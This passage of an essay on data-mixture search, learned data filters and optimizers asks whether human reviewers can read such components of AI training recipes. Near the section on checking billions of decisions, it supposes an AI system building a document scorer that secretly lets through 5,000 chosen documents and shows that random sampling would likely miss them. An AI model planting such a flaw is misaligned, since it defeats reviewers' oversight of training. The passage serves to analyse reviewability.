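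*CLIMB* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2025), from the chipmaker NVIDIA, changed this approach in two ways. First, it grouped documents automatically instead of relying on human labels such as "books" or "law". A neural network turned each document into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm sorted the documents into 1,000 groups, which the team pruned and merged into about 20. Second, it searched in rounds. The team tested 64 mixtures, fitted a predictor, used it to pick 32 promising mixtures to test next, and then repeated the process with 16 more. With the resulting mixture, a model with 1 billion parameters averaged 60.4 percent on benchmarks, against 59.4 for RegMix, 59.2 for DoReMi and 57.9 for random selection. Doubling the number of trials raised the score to 61.1.

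ADMIRE-BayesOpt uses Bayesian optimization to choose each trial and can also choose the size of the model to train. It balances how informative a trial is likely to be against the compute it needs, so it runs many trials on small models and a few on large ones. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues tested it on post-training data for models with up to 7 billion parameters, and report that in the largest experiments it found the best mixture more than five times as fast as RegMix.

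Tan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FastMix*, need just one small model. Drawing 30 percent of the training text from a source has the same average effect as drawing equally from all sources and giving that source's loss a weight of 0.3. A weight, unlike a sampling rate, can sit inside the formula that the optimizer differentiates. The search can therefore adjust the mixture by gradient descent, the method that already trains the network:

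∂L_val/∂αᵢ = −η ∇L_val · ∇Lᵢ

The left-hand side is the rate at which the validation loss changes as source i gets more weight, and η is the learning rate. The gradients on the right are of the validation loss and the loss on source i. If they point in similar directions, training on source i also lowers the validation loss, and the search gives that source more weight. Tan and colleagues trained a model with 1 billion parameters on 25 billion tokens from each method's mixture. FastMix averaged 48.2 over 14 benchmarks after a search of 1.3 GPU-hours. CLIMB averaged 47.5 after 71.9 GPU-hours, and RegMix 47.2 after 720.5.

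These scores suggest that later methods have mainly reduced the compute needed for search. The mixtures' scores differ by about one point, while the compute needed to find them fell by a factor of more than 500.

### Against a hand-chosen mixture

The first premise compares automated search with human choice, and several of the headline results do not test that. Diao and colleagues compared CLIMB with random selection and two automated methods. Their 1-billion-parameter model also beat Meta's similarly sized Llama 3.2 by 2 points, but the two models differ in much more than the data mixture. The speed-up for ADMIRE-BayesOpt is relative to RegMix, which is also automated. The mixtures in that study were random variations on one that human experts had tuned at length for Tülu 3, an open post-training project, so the search began with a good deal of human knowledge.

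Tan and colleagues did compare FastMix with a hand-tuned mixture of the Pile, and FastMix did better on the same data with the same model. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) give a fuller comparison in *Decouple Searching from Training*. They trained models with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters on mixtures from several methods, and ranked the results on general language tasks, code and mathematics against 96 models trained on random mixtures. Their own method, DeMix, trains a separate model on each of seven datasets and averages the models' parameters in different proportions, much as the K2 Team merged its five post-trained versions. Each average stands in for a model trained on the datasets in those proportions, so testing another mixture requires no further training.

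| Mixture | Tokens used in search (billions) | Average rank, 1.7B model | Average rank, 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 0 | 36.7 | 41.7 |
| Heuristic | 0 | 42.3 | 39.7 |
| RegMix, 112 short trials | 224 | 38.0 | 39.0 |
| RegMix, 56 longer trials | 448 | 28.0 | 34.0 |
| CLIMB, 112 short trials | 224 | 34.7 | 41.7 |
| CLIMB, 56 longer trials | 448 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
| DeMix, 224 merged models | 212 | 24.0 | 29.0 |

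A lower rank is better. The searches given ample compute clearly beat the heuristic mixture. The searches with short trials did not reliably beat it. On the larger model, RegMix was barely ahead of it and CLIMB was behind. Even the smallest search used four times as many tokens as the 50-billion-token training run of the 1.7B model. A company about to train on trillions of tokens would find a search of that size much easier to justify.

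For the smaller model, the heuristic mixture had the best code score in the table, at 24.6 percent against 22.5 for DeMix, but nearly the worst score on general tasks. Its poor average therefore comes partly from counting general tasks, code and mathematics equally. A developer who mainly wanted a coding model might have preferred the heuristic mixture.

### A rule that beat both

In *Optimizing Pretraining Data Mixtures with LLM-Estimated Utility*, Held, Paranjape and colleagues (2025) compared existing methods on equal terms by retraining nine baselines with the same data, architecture and code, at six scales up to 4.1 billion parameters. One set of experiments had much more text than the model could use. In the other, they shrank every source to imitate a long training run in which good text runs out and has to be repeated.

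Their hand-made mixture, taken from the open language model OLMo, sampled each source roughly in proportion to its size, but with twice as much Wikipedia and half as much general web text. The learned methods were DoReMi and Online Data Mixing, which adjusts the shares during training. UniMax performed best. It spreads the training tokens evenly over the sources but caps how often any source may repeat. Calculating the shares requires no training runs and no judgment about what the text contains. Suppose a developer has 100 billion tokens to allocate, allows no repetition, and has sources of 5, 40 and 500 billion tokens. Equal shares would be about 33 billion each, but the smallest source can supply only 5 billion. Splitting the rest equally would take 47.5 billion from each of the other two, but the middle source has only 40 billion, so the largest provides the remaining 55 billion.

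Held and colleagues ranked 15 mixtures, including some of their own, on every benchmark task at the largest scale. UniMax had an average rank of 3.8 with plentiful data and 3.7 with scarce data. The OLMo mixture, which people had made, averaged 9.5 and 5.4. The best of three versions of DoReMi ranked worse than the OLMo mixture in both cases, at 10.3 and 9.1. Online Data Mixing ranked better than the OLMo mixture when data were plentiful and worse when they were scarce.

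*Aioli* (2025), by Mayee Chen and colleagues, tested a different set of methods and reached a similar conclusion. No existing method consistently beat stratified sampling, which in their experiments gave every group of data an equal share, and some did much worse. The researchers traced the failures to inaccurate estimates of how the loss depends on the mixture. Their new method, which repeatedly re-estimated this relationship during training, beat equal shares on all six datasets.

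Neither result shows that search is useless, since Held and colleagues did not test RegMix or CLIMB, and they improved on UniMax themselves. Their method, UtiliMax, balances an estimate of each source's usefulness against the risk of relying too heavily on a few sources. One version got its estimates from 17 small training runs, and at the largest scale it ranked slightly behind UniMax. The other used a language model to rate 256 sample documents from each source. It took about 200 times less compute and ranked ahead of UniMax in both settings, with average ranks of 3.4 and 2.9. With plentiful data, its compute multiplier on mathematics was 10.6 against the OLMo mixture but only 1.4 against UniMax, so most of the gain over OLMo was available from UniMax, a rule simple enough to apply with a calculator.

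UniMax is an awkward case for the bitter lesson. People designed it, so it counts against the first premise, but it contains no human knowledge about the content of the data, which is the kind Sutton warned against. In their survey *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) conclude that learned mixtures generally beat simple rules for a given training budget. They add that developers still tend to start from the rules, because these take almost no compute and behave predictably.

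### Why small runs mislead

The mixture that works best in a search's proxy runs may not be the best for the full run. Zhou and colleagues isolated one reason, which is that a longer run with the same mixture repeats a small dataset more times. They combined WikiText, a set of about 117 million tokens from high-quality Wikipedia articles, with enough web text that none of it had to repeat. For a model with 1.17 billion parameters trained on 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture was 15 percent WikiText. Judging by runs one-sixteenth as long, the best mixture would have been WikiText alone.

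The short run went through WikiText only about twice, which does little harm, but the same mixture would have repeated it 32 times in the full run. After a few repetitions, a model gains less and less from each pass, so the full run needed far more web text. Shrinking the good source along with the run corrects for this. If the full run has T tokens, and a share h of them comes from a source of n tokens, the model sees that source Th/n times. Cutting both T and n to a sixteenth leaves this number unchanged. This correction reduced the error in the short run's recommended share from 0.85 to 0.10.

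The correction made the prediction worse for a model with only 30 million parameters, because the model needed more distinct text than the shrunken source contained. For the largest model, extrapolating from four uncorrected run lengths eventually became more accurate than the correction, but those runs used 94 percent as many tokens as the full run they were meant to replace. Zhou and colleagues also scored their models only on the high-quality text and stopped at a scale far below that of commercial models.

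The finding helps explain why UniMax does so well, since its cap on repetition accounts for what short proxy runs fail to reveal. Tan and colleagues, some of whom work at the Chinese technology company Tencent, also recommend a strict cap, for instance at three times a source's original size. They found that the mathematical penalties meant to keep a search from favouring a few sources did not work particularly well on industrial data.

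Small trials can also be poor predictors of larger runs. Li and colleagues measured how well short trials predict the ranking of mixtures after 50 billion tokens of training, using a correlation that is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. With trials of 2 billion tokens, it averaged 0.53 overall but only 0.20 among the best quarter of the mixtures, so the trials could weed out bad mixtures but could hardly tell the good ones apart. Trials six times as long raised the figures to 0.82 and 0.57. Jiang and colleagues found that predictions of a larger model's loss varied widely when they were based on only a few small models. Tan and colleagues warn that models with fewer than 0.5 billion parameters give noisy mixtures in industrial use, although they used a far smaller proxy in their own pre-training experiment.

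Some results for small proxies are more encouraging. CLIMB lost only 0.3 points when Diao and colleagues replaced its 350-million-parameter proxy with one of 62 million. Mao and Du found that their formula, fitted to RegMix's tiny models, largely preserved the ranking of mixtures for models with up to 1 billion parameters. Both studies used fairly simple targets, such as common-sense questions or the loss on text. Developers now care most about harder skills such as mathematics and code, and Li and colleagues argue that small proxies fail mainly on these, because a barely trained model can hardly do them.

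### Searching outward from a hand-made mixture

Poolside's AutoMixer combines human choice with search. The company had trained its larger model, Laguna M.1, on a hand-designed data mixture, but came to think that it repeated the most valuable sources too often and divided the rest of the budget badly. For Laguna XS.2, it started from a hand-designed mixture and searched similar mixtures.

The data fell into more than 50 groups. Poolside drew about 60 random variations on its starting mixture and trained a model with about 0.5 billion parameters on about 60 billion tokens of each, or roughly 3.6 trillion tokens in total. It then fitted a separate predictor for each of five areas, such as coding and mathematical reasoning, and looked for the mixture with the best weighted sum of predicted scores. Poolside limited how far the search could move from the starting mixture and penalized it for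 approaching that limit. This restriction rules out any excellent mixture that is very different from the human-designed one, but it also protects against the kind of error Zhou and colleagues found, where the results of a short run lead to an absurd recommendation.

Poolside tested the mixture found by the search against its own starting mixture, which professionals had chosen by hand, using a model with 3 billion parameters trained on 1.5 trillion tokens. Scores rose by 43 percent on one coding benchmark and by 41 percent on a set of school mathematics problems. They also rose by 16 to 39 percent on three coding-related benchmarks that the search had not used. Scores fell slightly on several common-sense benchmarks and by 6.8 percent on one set of science questions.

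These gains are much larger than a good guess would leave available in the parabola example, so they are probably the best single piece of evidence that the first premise holds for mixtures. However, the figures are relative changes, which look large when the starting score is low. The search also optimized directly for the kind of benchmarks later used to measure its success, which the people who designed the starting mixture may not have done. It is still hard to believe that a professional team could have found the same mixture by reasoning about more than 50 interacting sources.

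### What a reviewer would hold

The output of all this computation is easy to read. Poolside summarizes the final mixture for Laguna XS.2 in eight numbers:

| Data group | Share (%) |
|---|---|
| Raw code | 30.6 |
| Synthetic data and text about code | 25.4 |
| Web | 25.2 |
| Mathematics | 9.0 |
| General knowledge | 6.6 |
| Instruction-like text | 1.4 |
| Academic papers | 1.1 |
| Books | 0.7 |

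A reviewer could understand this within a minute, and the full list of more than 50 groups in perhaps an hour. The learning rate is a single number. The search results that produced the largest gains in these examples would therefore satisfy a rule that required only readability.

There are two exceptions. The first is a mixture whose data groups have no descriptions, because a reviewer can't interpret a weight without knowing what data it applies to. In one of CLIMB's searches, most of the weight went to four groups with labels such as C8 and C18. A neural network and a clustering algorithm had produced the groups, and Diao and colleagues had to examine their contents afterwards to find out what topics they covered. The second exception is a mixture that changes during training. The method of Jiang and colleagues repeatedly estimates how fast the model is learning from each source and adjusts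 the shares accordingly, which adds less than 0.4 percent to the training time of a model with 1.3 billion parameters. A reviewer could read the update rule before training starts, but not the mixture, which is determined during the run.

The searches produce some explanations, but far fewer than readable numbers. Mao and Du's formula shows which pairs of sources help each other, and it predicted nearly as well as a more opaque method. Chen, Ouyang and colleagues analysed their trials and found that No Robots, a general instruction dataset, had a surprisingly strong influence on a test of following precise instructions. They found the reason by looking through the dataset themselves, where many examples had strict instructions of this kind.

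More often, developers can explain the general direction of a choice but not the exact value. Poolside can explain why a coding model needs a lot of code, but the figure of 30.6 percent comes only from predicted scores. Sometimes there may be no further reason to find. In the parabola example, a search would return 32.5 percent, although nobody could measure the difference between that and 30. If a reviewer asked the developer to use 30 instead, the change would do no detectable harm, but the reviewer still wouldn't know why the curve has its minimum where it does.

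## Learned data selection and filtering

A data mixture treats every document in a source alike, so a clear explanation of photosynthesis and a page of broken menu text count equally towards the web's share. Data selection instead evaluates each document separately. A web-scale collection contains billions of documents, too many to judge by hand, so developers either write rules for a program to apply or train a neural network to evaluate them. Such a network is the part of a training recipe most likely to be both impossible for people to interpret and more effective than any alternative they could interpret.

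### Rules and classifiers

Most open training sets begin with Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Rule-based filters check each page against explicit criteria. One rule keeps a page only if words from a list of eight, including "the", "of" and "with", occur at least twice. Another drops pages in which too many lines or phrases repeat. C4, a cleaned version of Common Crawl, leaves out lines that do not end in a punctuation mark. People can read such rules and spot side effects, such as the punctuation rule deleting lines of poetry.

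A classifier filter learns from examples. For the open dataset DCLM-Baseline, researchers trained a small classifier to tell good documents from ordinary web pages. Their examples of good documents were Reddit posts that explain things in simple terms, and instructions and answers meant for training chatbots. They chose this combination by testing candidates against benchmarks, so the definition of a good document came from both human judgment and search.

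The classifier uses fastText, which is about as simple as a neural network can be. In effect, it learns one number for each word or short phrase and averages these numbers over the document. A reviewer could print the thousand words that raise the score most, but the full table can have millions of entries, so it can't be read like a rule that fits on a page.

Experiments in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), by researchers at Apple, allow a comparison of the two approaches. The researchers started from web text that had already passed a set of rule-based filters, and trained models with 7 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. The average score on ten benchmarks was 63.3 with no further filtering, and 64.8 when the DCLM-Baseline classifier selected the best tenth of the text. Their smaller-scale experiments imply that adding the classifier to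 the rules gives a compute multiplier of about 2.6. This is good evidence for the first premise, although the classifier is much simpler than the word "network" suggests.

### How DataRater learns what to keep

In *DataRater*, Calian, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a rater without human examples of good documents. The rater is a network with 50 million parameters that reads a passage and outputs a score. It learns from how its scores affect a second network, the inner model, which is an ordinary language model with 400 million parameters.

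Each round starts with a batch of passages. The rater gives passage i a score sᵢ, and the following formula turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The inner model then takes a training step in which each passage counts in proportion to its weight. After two such steps, the program measures the inner model's loss on held-out text, called the outer loss. It then computes how slightly different rater parameters would have changed the outer loss, and adjusts those parameters to lower it.

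That last calculation passes gradients back through the inner model's training. For a single step of plain gradient descent with learning rate α, it starts from

∂L/∂wᵢ = −α ∇L · gᵢ

Here L is the outer loss, ∇L is its gradient after the step, and gᵢ is the gradient of the loss on passage i. When the two gradients point in similar directions, the update to the rater's parameters raises the passage's score. Because the same network scores every passage, the update also raises the scores of similar passages that have not yet come up. FastMix uses the same product of gradients for whole sources.

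Passing gradients through several steps takes a lot of memory. Calian and colleagues tried up to eight steps and found that two worked about as well as more. They also trained eight inner models at once and restarted them periodically, so that the rater would learn from models at different stages of training. They then used the trained rater to discard the lowest-scoring passages. They chose how much to discard by testing five proportions on a small model.

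The researchers trained one rater for each of three datasets. C4/noclean is a version of C4 with less cleaning, and the Pile had the least filtering of the three. The table gives results for 1-billion-parameter models, first without the rater and then with it. HellaSwag tests whether a model can choose the sensible continuation of a passage.

| Dataset | Discarded (%) | Loss on held-out text from the dataset | Loss on Wikipedia | HellaSwag (%) |
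|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pile | 75 | 2.08 → 2.03 | 2.35 → 2.24 | 41.5 → 46.2 |
| C4/noclean | 50 | 1.64 → 1.59 | 3.01 → 2.99 | 35.0 → 36.9 |
| C4 | 10 | 2.64 → 2.63 | 2.95 → 2.97 | 50.3 → 50.8 |

The rater helped most on the lowest-quality datasets. On the Pile and C4/noclean, models trained on filtered data matched the unfiltered model's performance with a net saving of up to 46.6 percent of the computation, a compute multiplier of about 1.9. On C4, the gains were small, and some scores got worse. The savings account for the computation needed to run the filter but not to train the rater, which took 58.4 percent as much as training one model with 1 billion parameters. A developer would therefore have to use the filtered data for more than one model of that size, or for a larger one, to save computation overall.

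All of these gains are relative to unfiltered data, but testing the first premise requires a comparison with hand-written rules. The table allows a rough one, since C4 comes from the same crawl as C4/noclean but was cleaned with more hand-written rules. The rater raised the HellaSwag score on C4/noclean from 35.0 to 36.9 percent, while a model trained on C4 without a rater scored 50.3 percent. The C4 model also did better on Wikipedia and the other four benchmarks. The comparison is unfair to the rater, because Calian and colleagues trained it to speed up learning of the uncleaned text, including the junk. Still, it shows that a sophisticated learned filter with an unhelpful objective can perform much worse than a few hand-written rules.

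One of their side experiments is better evidence for the objection. They tried learning weights for whole sources, as the mixture methods do, for individual tokens, and for whole passages, and weighting passages worked best. If that holds in general, a short list of mixture weights cannot capture everything a rater has learned.

### What the rater rejects, and how far it transfers

Many of the rater's low scores on the Pile are unsurprising. They went to text with the wrong character encoding, errors from scanned documents, long blank stretches, tables of numbers, private encryption keys and English written entirely in capitals. A programmer could write a rule for each of these. The rater also gave low scores to text in other languages. That makes sense for a dataset that is more than 97 percent English, but it would be a serious fault when choosing training data for a model meant for worldwide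 use. Calian and colleagues warn that a rater can amplify any such bias in its held-out data.

The rater transferred well across model sizes. It was trained with only 400-million-parameter inner models, but it improved 73 of 84 results for models with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. The best proportion of data to discard was also the same at every size.

Transfer between datasets is harder. In *Scalable, Transferable Meta-network for Data Selection Requires a Different Loss*, Du, Li and Yang (2026) point out that DataRater needed a separate rater for each dataset, and that nobody had shown a selection network of this kind working on data unlike its training data. They analysed a related method and found that its objective makes documents compete for weight. As good documents gain weight, the average rises and the rest fall below it, until one document has nearly all the weight. Longer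 training therefore makes the network worse at telling good data from bad. The objective also favours features that are easy to learn, even if they mislead on new data.

Du and colleagues train a selection network by comparing two language models. One trains only on the ordinary data, while the other also trains on examples of the target task. If the second model predicts a document much better than the first, the document is probably relevant to the task. The selection network learns to predict this difference. Du and colleagues report that the network works on new datasets, but they tested it on safety training and instruction-following, not on pre-training.

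### Choosing data to match a test

Developers already tune their filters against benchmarks by trial and error. The Apple researchers made this explicit with a method they call benchmark-targeted ranking. They took more than 14,000 examples from ten benchmarks and a sample of 10 million web documents, and represented the meaning of each numerically, as CLIMB does. They then ranked the documents by similarity to each example and scored each document by its best rank, so a page that closely matches one example scores higher than a page vaguely related to many. Finally, they trained a fastText classifier to recognize the top-scoring tenth of the sample and applied it to the whole collection.

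The average score on the ten benchmarks rose to 66.5, compared with 64.8 for the DCLM-Baseline classifier. Across two collections of web text, the compute multiplier over existing classifier filters was between 1.8 and 2.8. But on 39 other benchmarks, the same models averaged 44.2, compared with 46.3 for models trained with the DCLM-Baseline classifier. When the researchers targeted those 39 benchmarks instead, the average on the original ten was 65.0, about the same as with DCLM-Baseline. The filter improved the abilities it was optimized for, partly at the expense of others.

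The complexity of the scorer mattered little, which is encouraging for someone worried about readability. In a smaller experiment, the researchers replaced fastText with a language model of 302 million parameters. The language model predicted which documents belonged in the top tenth with 82.4 percent accuracy, against 75.4 for fastText. Yet models trained on its selections scored 61.6 on average, against 62.2 with fastText, a result the researchers could not explain.

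Very different selections can be equally good. The filter aimed at the 39 benchmarks produced models that performed almost identically to those from the DCLM-Baseline classifier, although the two filters agreed on only 32 percent of the documents in their top tenths. This resembles the Rashomon effect and suggests that some readable selection might be equally good too, but the rules in these experiments did clearly worse than either classifier.

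The best filter also depended on the amount of computation. With small budgets, keeping only the top 3 percent of the text worked best, while at 10²³ operations the best share was about 30 percent. The researchers fitted the formula

F = 4 × 10⁻⁵ × C^0.25

where F is the percentage of tokens to keep and C is the number of operations in the training run. Under this formula, ten thousand times more computation means keeping ten times as much of the text. It reaches 100 percent at about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, which is within reach of today's developers. But the text in this experiment had already been through some cleaning, and about 30 percent of it was machine-written rephrasing of web pages, so keeping all of it is not the same as using the raw web. The researchers also warn that the formula may fail near 100 percent. The best share rises much more slowly when a developer trains a model of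 fixed size for longer, which is common in commercial practice.

### When no filter wins

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, ask whether filtering helps at all when computation is unlimited. They define the best loss anyone can get from a dataset D as

L*(D) = min over M, N of ℓ(A(D, M, N))

Here A is the training procedure, M is the number of parameters, N is the number of training steps, and ℓ is the loss of the resulting model. The minimum is over every combination of M and N, no matter how much compute it requires. For a filter f, the question is whether L*(f(D)) is lower than L*(D).

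To make the question affordable, they drew a random sample of about 670 million tokens from a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl. They then applied five filters to the sample:

| Filter | What it keeps | Share of tokens kept (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop words | Pages with at least two common English words | 50.4 |
| Repetition | Pages without much duplicated text | 45.3 |
| English | Pages that a fastText classifier rates as English | 28.2 |
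| RefinedWeb | Pages that pass these three filters and others like them | 13 |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb pages that the DCLM classifier rates highly, without duplicates | 2.1 |

For each version, they trained models of several sizes for different lengths of time, repeating the data as needed. They judged the models by their average loss on three clean datasets: C4, a set of educational web pages, and a set of machine-written texts. Because the datasets were clean, the test did not reward a model for predicting junk.

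With little computation, the unfiltered sample was the worst choice, but with enough training it became the best for models with 330 million parameters or more. At 1 billion parameters it reached a loss of 3.37, the lowest of all, and was still improving with model size. At 15 million parameters it showed no sign of ever catching up with the first four filters. DCLM-Baseline left only about 14 million tokens, so it might have lost only because it had too little text. The unfiltered sample still won when the test was repeated with 100 million tokens of DCLM-Baseline.

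The researchers then added two kinds of junk: random sequences drawn from 10,000 made-up words, and extra web pages with their words shuffled. Both hurt the smallest model. As models grew, the made-up words did less damage and the shuffled pages eventually helped. At 330 million parameters, models trained with shuffled pages overtook the model trained on the original sample alone after about 11 billion tokens, except when there was eight times as much shuffled text as original text. In that case, the loss was still falling when training stopped. A shuffled sentence about the capital of France still contains both "France" and "Paris", so a model can learn that the words belong together.

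A simple mathematical model suggests why size matters. Suppose the data contain several unrelated tasks, and a linear model has room to represent only r of them. If the tasks have strengths σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, the best such model has an error, beyond unavoidable noise, of

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + …

With strengths of 3, 2 and 1, a model with room for one task has an error of 4 + 1 = 5, a model with room for two has an error of 1, and a model with room for all three has none. Junk is like an extra task that crowds out something useful in a small model but not in a large one. Language models are not linear, so this analogy does not prove that the result holds at larger scales.

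False statements are a different matter. A model that often reads that Copenhagen is the capital of France will learn it, however large it is. In a second mathematical model, let p be the share of relevant examples that are correct, and let r be the proportion of wrong examples that pass the filter divided by the proportion of correct ones that do. Filtering then improves the model's error by

−log(p + (1 − p)r)

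If half the examples are correct and the filter removes half of the wrong ones, the improvement is 0.29. If 95 percent are correct, it is only 0.03. A filter that discards a larger share of the correct examples than of the wrong ones makes r greater than one, and the model gets worse. Mohri and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to compare web pages with questions from a knowledge test in four subjects. Pages that supported the right answer were more than ten times as common as pages that contradicted it. The check was small, and it is weak evidence about subjects such as nutrition or politics, where false claims may be much more common.

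### How far away is the crossover?

The amount of training needed before unfiltered text outperforms RefinedWeb grows quickly with the size of the dataset. For the 1-billion-parameter model, this took about one pass through a 670-million-token sample, three passes with 2 billion tokens, and ten with 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues fitted these trends in two ways, assuming either 600 training tokens per parameter or four passes through the data. Both fits predict that all 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl will outperform RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ operations.

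The two fits agree well, but they extrapolate from samples of at most 10 billion tokens to a collection 24,000 times larger. The training run they describe, four passes through Common Crawl at 10³⁰ operations, also implies a model with about 170 trillion parameters, by the standard estimate of six operations per parameter per token. That is roughly 450 times as many parameters as the largest K2-Horizon model has.

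By comparison, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The gap is therefore a factor of about ten thousand. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record computing capacity of a single data centre has doubled every seven months. If training runs grew at that pace, closing the gap would take nearly eight years. It could take less time, since Mohri and colleagues cite a forecast of runs with 10²⁹ operations by 2030. It could also take much longer if developers keep finding ways to train better models without larger runs.

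### A bitter lesson that helps the reviewer

On its face, this result is what Sutton would predict, because human-designed filters helped only while computation was scarce. But the objection to a review rule also depends on the best method being hard to read, and the best method here was to train on everything, which is as easy to review as any selection rule. Both the hand-written rules and the DCLM-Baseline classifier, the most heavily learned filter in the test, did worse.

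If the projection is right, a review rule would eventually cause no loss of performance in this part of the recipe. At 10²⁶ operations, however, developers are still short of computation in the relevant sense, and Mohri and colleagues expect filtering to remain important while that is true. A developer who gave up classifiers today would lose performance, although fastText seems to provide much of the benefit without a large network. Mohri and colleagues did not test DataRater, synthetic data, changes of mixture during training, or post-training, any of which might move the crossover.

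Leaving a dataset unfiltered also makes it harder for a reviewer to know what is in it. The selection rule is quick to read, but the reviewer has nearly 50 times as much text to consider as with DCLM-Baseline, so the recipe's effects on the model may be harder to foresee.

### Filters that withhold knowledge

Developers may filter training data for reasons other than performance. For example, a developer may remove instructions for making biological weapons even if including them would lower the loss. The finding that models eventually perform better with unfiltered data does not apply to such filters. If anything, it strengthens the case for them, since it suggests that large models can learn from text that is useless to smaller ones.

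Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested this kind of filter on a harmless stand-in by trying to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping related knowledge such as biology. Most earlier filters removed whole documents, but a news story about Syria may contain only one sentence about a disease. Rathi and Radford therefore classified individual tokens. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the text, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the stronger version, they also replaced each medical token with a placeholder.

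The researchers needed training examples with a label on every token. They used a tool that breaks a language model's internal activity into recognizable features, and picked out about 600 features related to medicine. They labelled a token medical if it strongly activated at least two of these, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker activations. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens. It reads the context on both sides of each token because a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. Its accuracy score was 0.89 out of 1.

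The effect grew with model size. For models with 1.8 billion parameters, replacing medical tokens raised the loss on medical text to the level of an unfiltered model trained with 7,000 times less computation. Filtering whole documents raised it to the level of a model trained with about 30 times less. The models trained with token filtering scored close to chance on two medical exams, slightly worse in biology and not noticeably worse in other subjects. The medical knowledge was also harder to restore through retraining than when a leading method had removed it after training.

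Rathi and Radford tested only small models and a harmless subject. They warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses, or from documents supplied by a user. When they flipped some of the classifier's labels at random, even a small increase in the error rate made the filter much less effective.

A strict review rule that excludes unreadable components would exclude these filters, even though their purpose is safety, because the classifier is a neural network that makes a decision about every token. A list of forbidden words would be readable, and Rathi and Radford cite an earlier experiment in which filtering with such a list made a model with 6.9 billion parameters ten times more resistant to retraining than the best safeguards added afterwards. But a word list cannot distinguish one kind of virus from another. Anyone drafting a review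 rule would have to either exempt safety filters or accept a cruder filter that people can read.

### Checking billions of decisions

No reviewer can check every decision a document scorer makes, let alone a token classifier, but the objective is short enough to check. In benchmark-targeted ranking, the objective is a list of benchmarks, and a reviewer who saw only the ten original names could reasonably ask what would happen to other abilities. DataRater's objective is the loss on a particular held-out dataset, which Calian and colleagues recommend auditing before anyone releases the curated data. *SkillRater* (2026), a successor to DataRater for models that handle images as well as text, trains a separate rater for each ability, such as reading text in images, so a reviewer can check several narrow objectives instead of one broad one.

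Aggregate statistics can show what the scorer does with that objective. The developer can report the share of text that survives from each source, language, topic and period, which summarizes billions of decisions in a table much like a data mixture. Calian and colleagues reported such figures for the Pile, which show how the balance of sources shifts as the filter gets stricter. A breakdown by language would reveal a scorer that discards nearly everything not in English, but not a bias within a category, such as a preference for one side of a medical controversy.

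Reviewers can also read samples, although this works much better for common errors than for rare ones. Suppose a scorer has judged ten billion documents, and a reviewer checks 3,000 of the decisions at random without finding a mistake. The reviewer can then be 95 percent confident that the error rate is below 0.1 percent, but there could still be up to ten million mistakes. Checking the highest scores, the lowest scores and the borderline cases would catch more of them. A deliberate flaw could affect far fewer documents. If an AI system had built the scorer to let through 5,000 particular documents, the random sample would have about one chance in 670 of including any of them.

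## Learned optimizers and update rules, and readable versions of them

A document scorer affects which text a model learns from, but a rule written by people still determines how that text changes the model. The objection is strongest when a neural network replaces that rule too, because every parameter of the next model then depends on calculations that no reviewer can follow. Such networks have not yet clearly outperformed readable rules in pre-training. One has done so in reinforcement learning on video games, though the evidence is mixed on whether a readable rule could match it.

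### What an optimizer does

After each batch of text, the simplest optimizer, plain gradient descent, makes the following change, in the notation used for Lion:

w ← w − ηg

This rule uses the same learning rate η for every parameter, which is a problem when their gradients g differ widely in size. If one parameter has a gradient of 100 and another has a gradient of 0.01, the first moves 10,000 times as far. A learning rate low enough to keep the first stable barely changes the second.

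AdamW corrects for this with two running averages for each parameter:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

w ← w − η(m / (√v + ε) + λw)

The momentum m and the weight decay λ work as they do in Lion, while v averages the squares of recent gradients. The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. If a gradient has stayed at 100 for a while, m and √v are both 100, so their ratio is 1. A steady gradient of 0.01 gives the same ratio, so the parameter moves by about η in either case. If a gradient keeps changing sign, m is close to zero while √v stays large, so the parameter hardly moves.

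AdamW treats every parameter separately. Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues published in 2024, works on a whole matrix of parameters at once. Any matrix amounts to a rotation, a set of stretches along perpendicular directions, and another rotation. Mathematicians write this as M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ contains the stretches. Muon takes the momentum matrix and sets all of its stretches to one:

UΣVᵀ → UVᵀ

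Suppose the stretches are 10, 1 and 0.1. An ordinary momentum step would change the model mostly in the first direction, whereas Muon changes it equally in all three. An exact calculation would be slow, so Muon scales the matrix down and then repeats an approximation several times:

X ← aX + b(XXᵀ)X + c(XXᵀ)²X

With a = 3.44, b = −4.78 and c = 2.03, a stretch of 0.1 becomes 0.34 after one repetition and 0.99 after two. Later repetitions keep it between roughly 0.7 and 1.1.

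Muon is readable, since Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) print its complete procedure in 13 lines in *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*. However, *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) says that when and why Muon beats AdamW is not yet well enough understood.

### Training a network to update another network

A learned optimizer replaces part of these formulas with a neural network. *Celo2* (Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky, 2026) describes a small one. For each model parameter, the network receives the parameter's value, its gradient, momentum averages with three memory lengths, an average of squared gradients and a few related statistics. It outputs one number, the proposed step. The same network handles every parameter. It has two hidden layers of eight units and only a few hundred weights.

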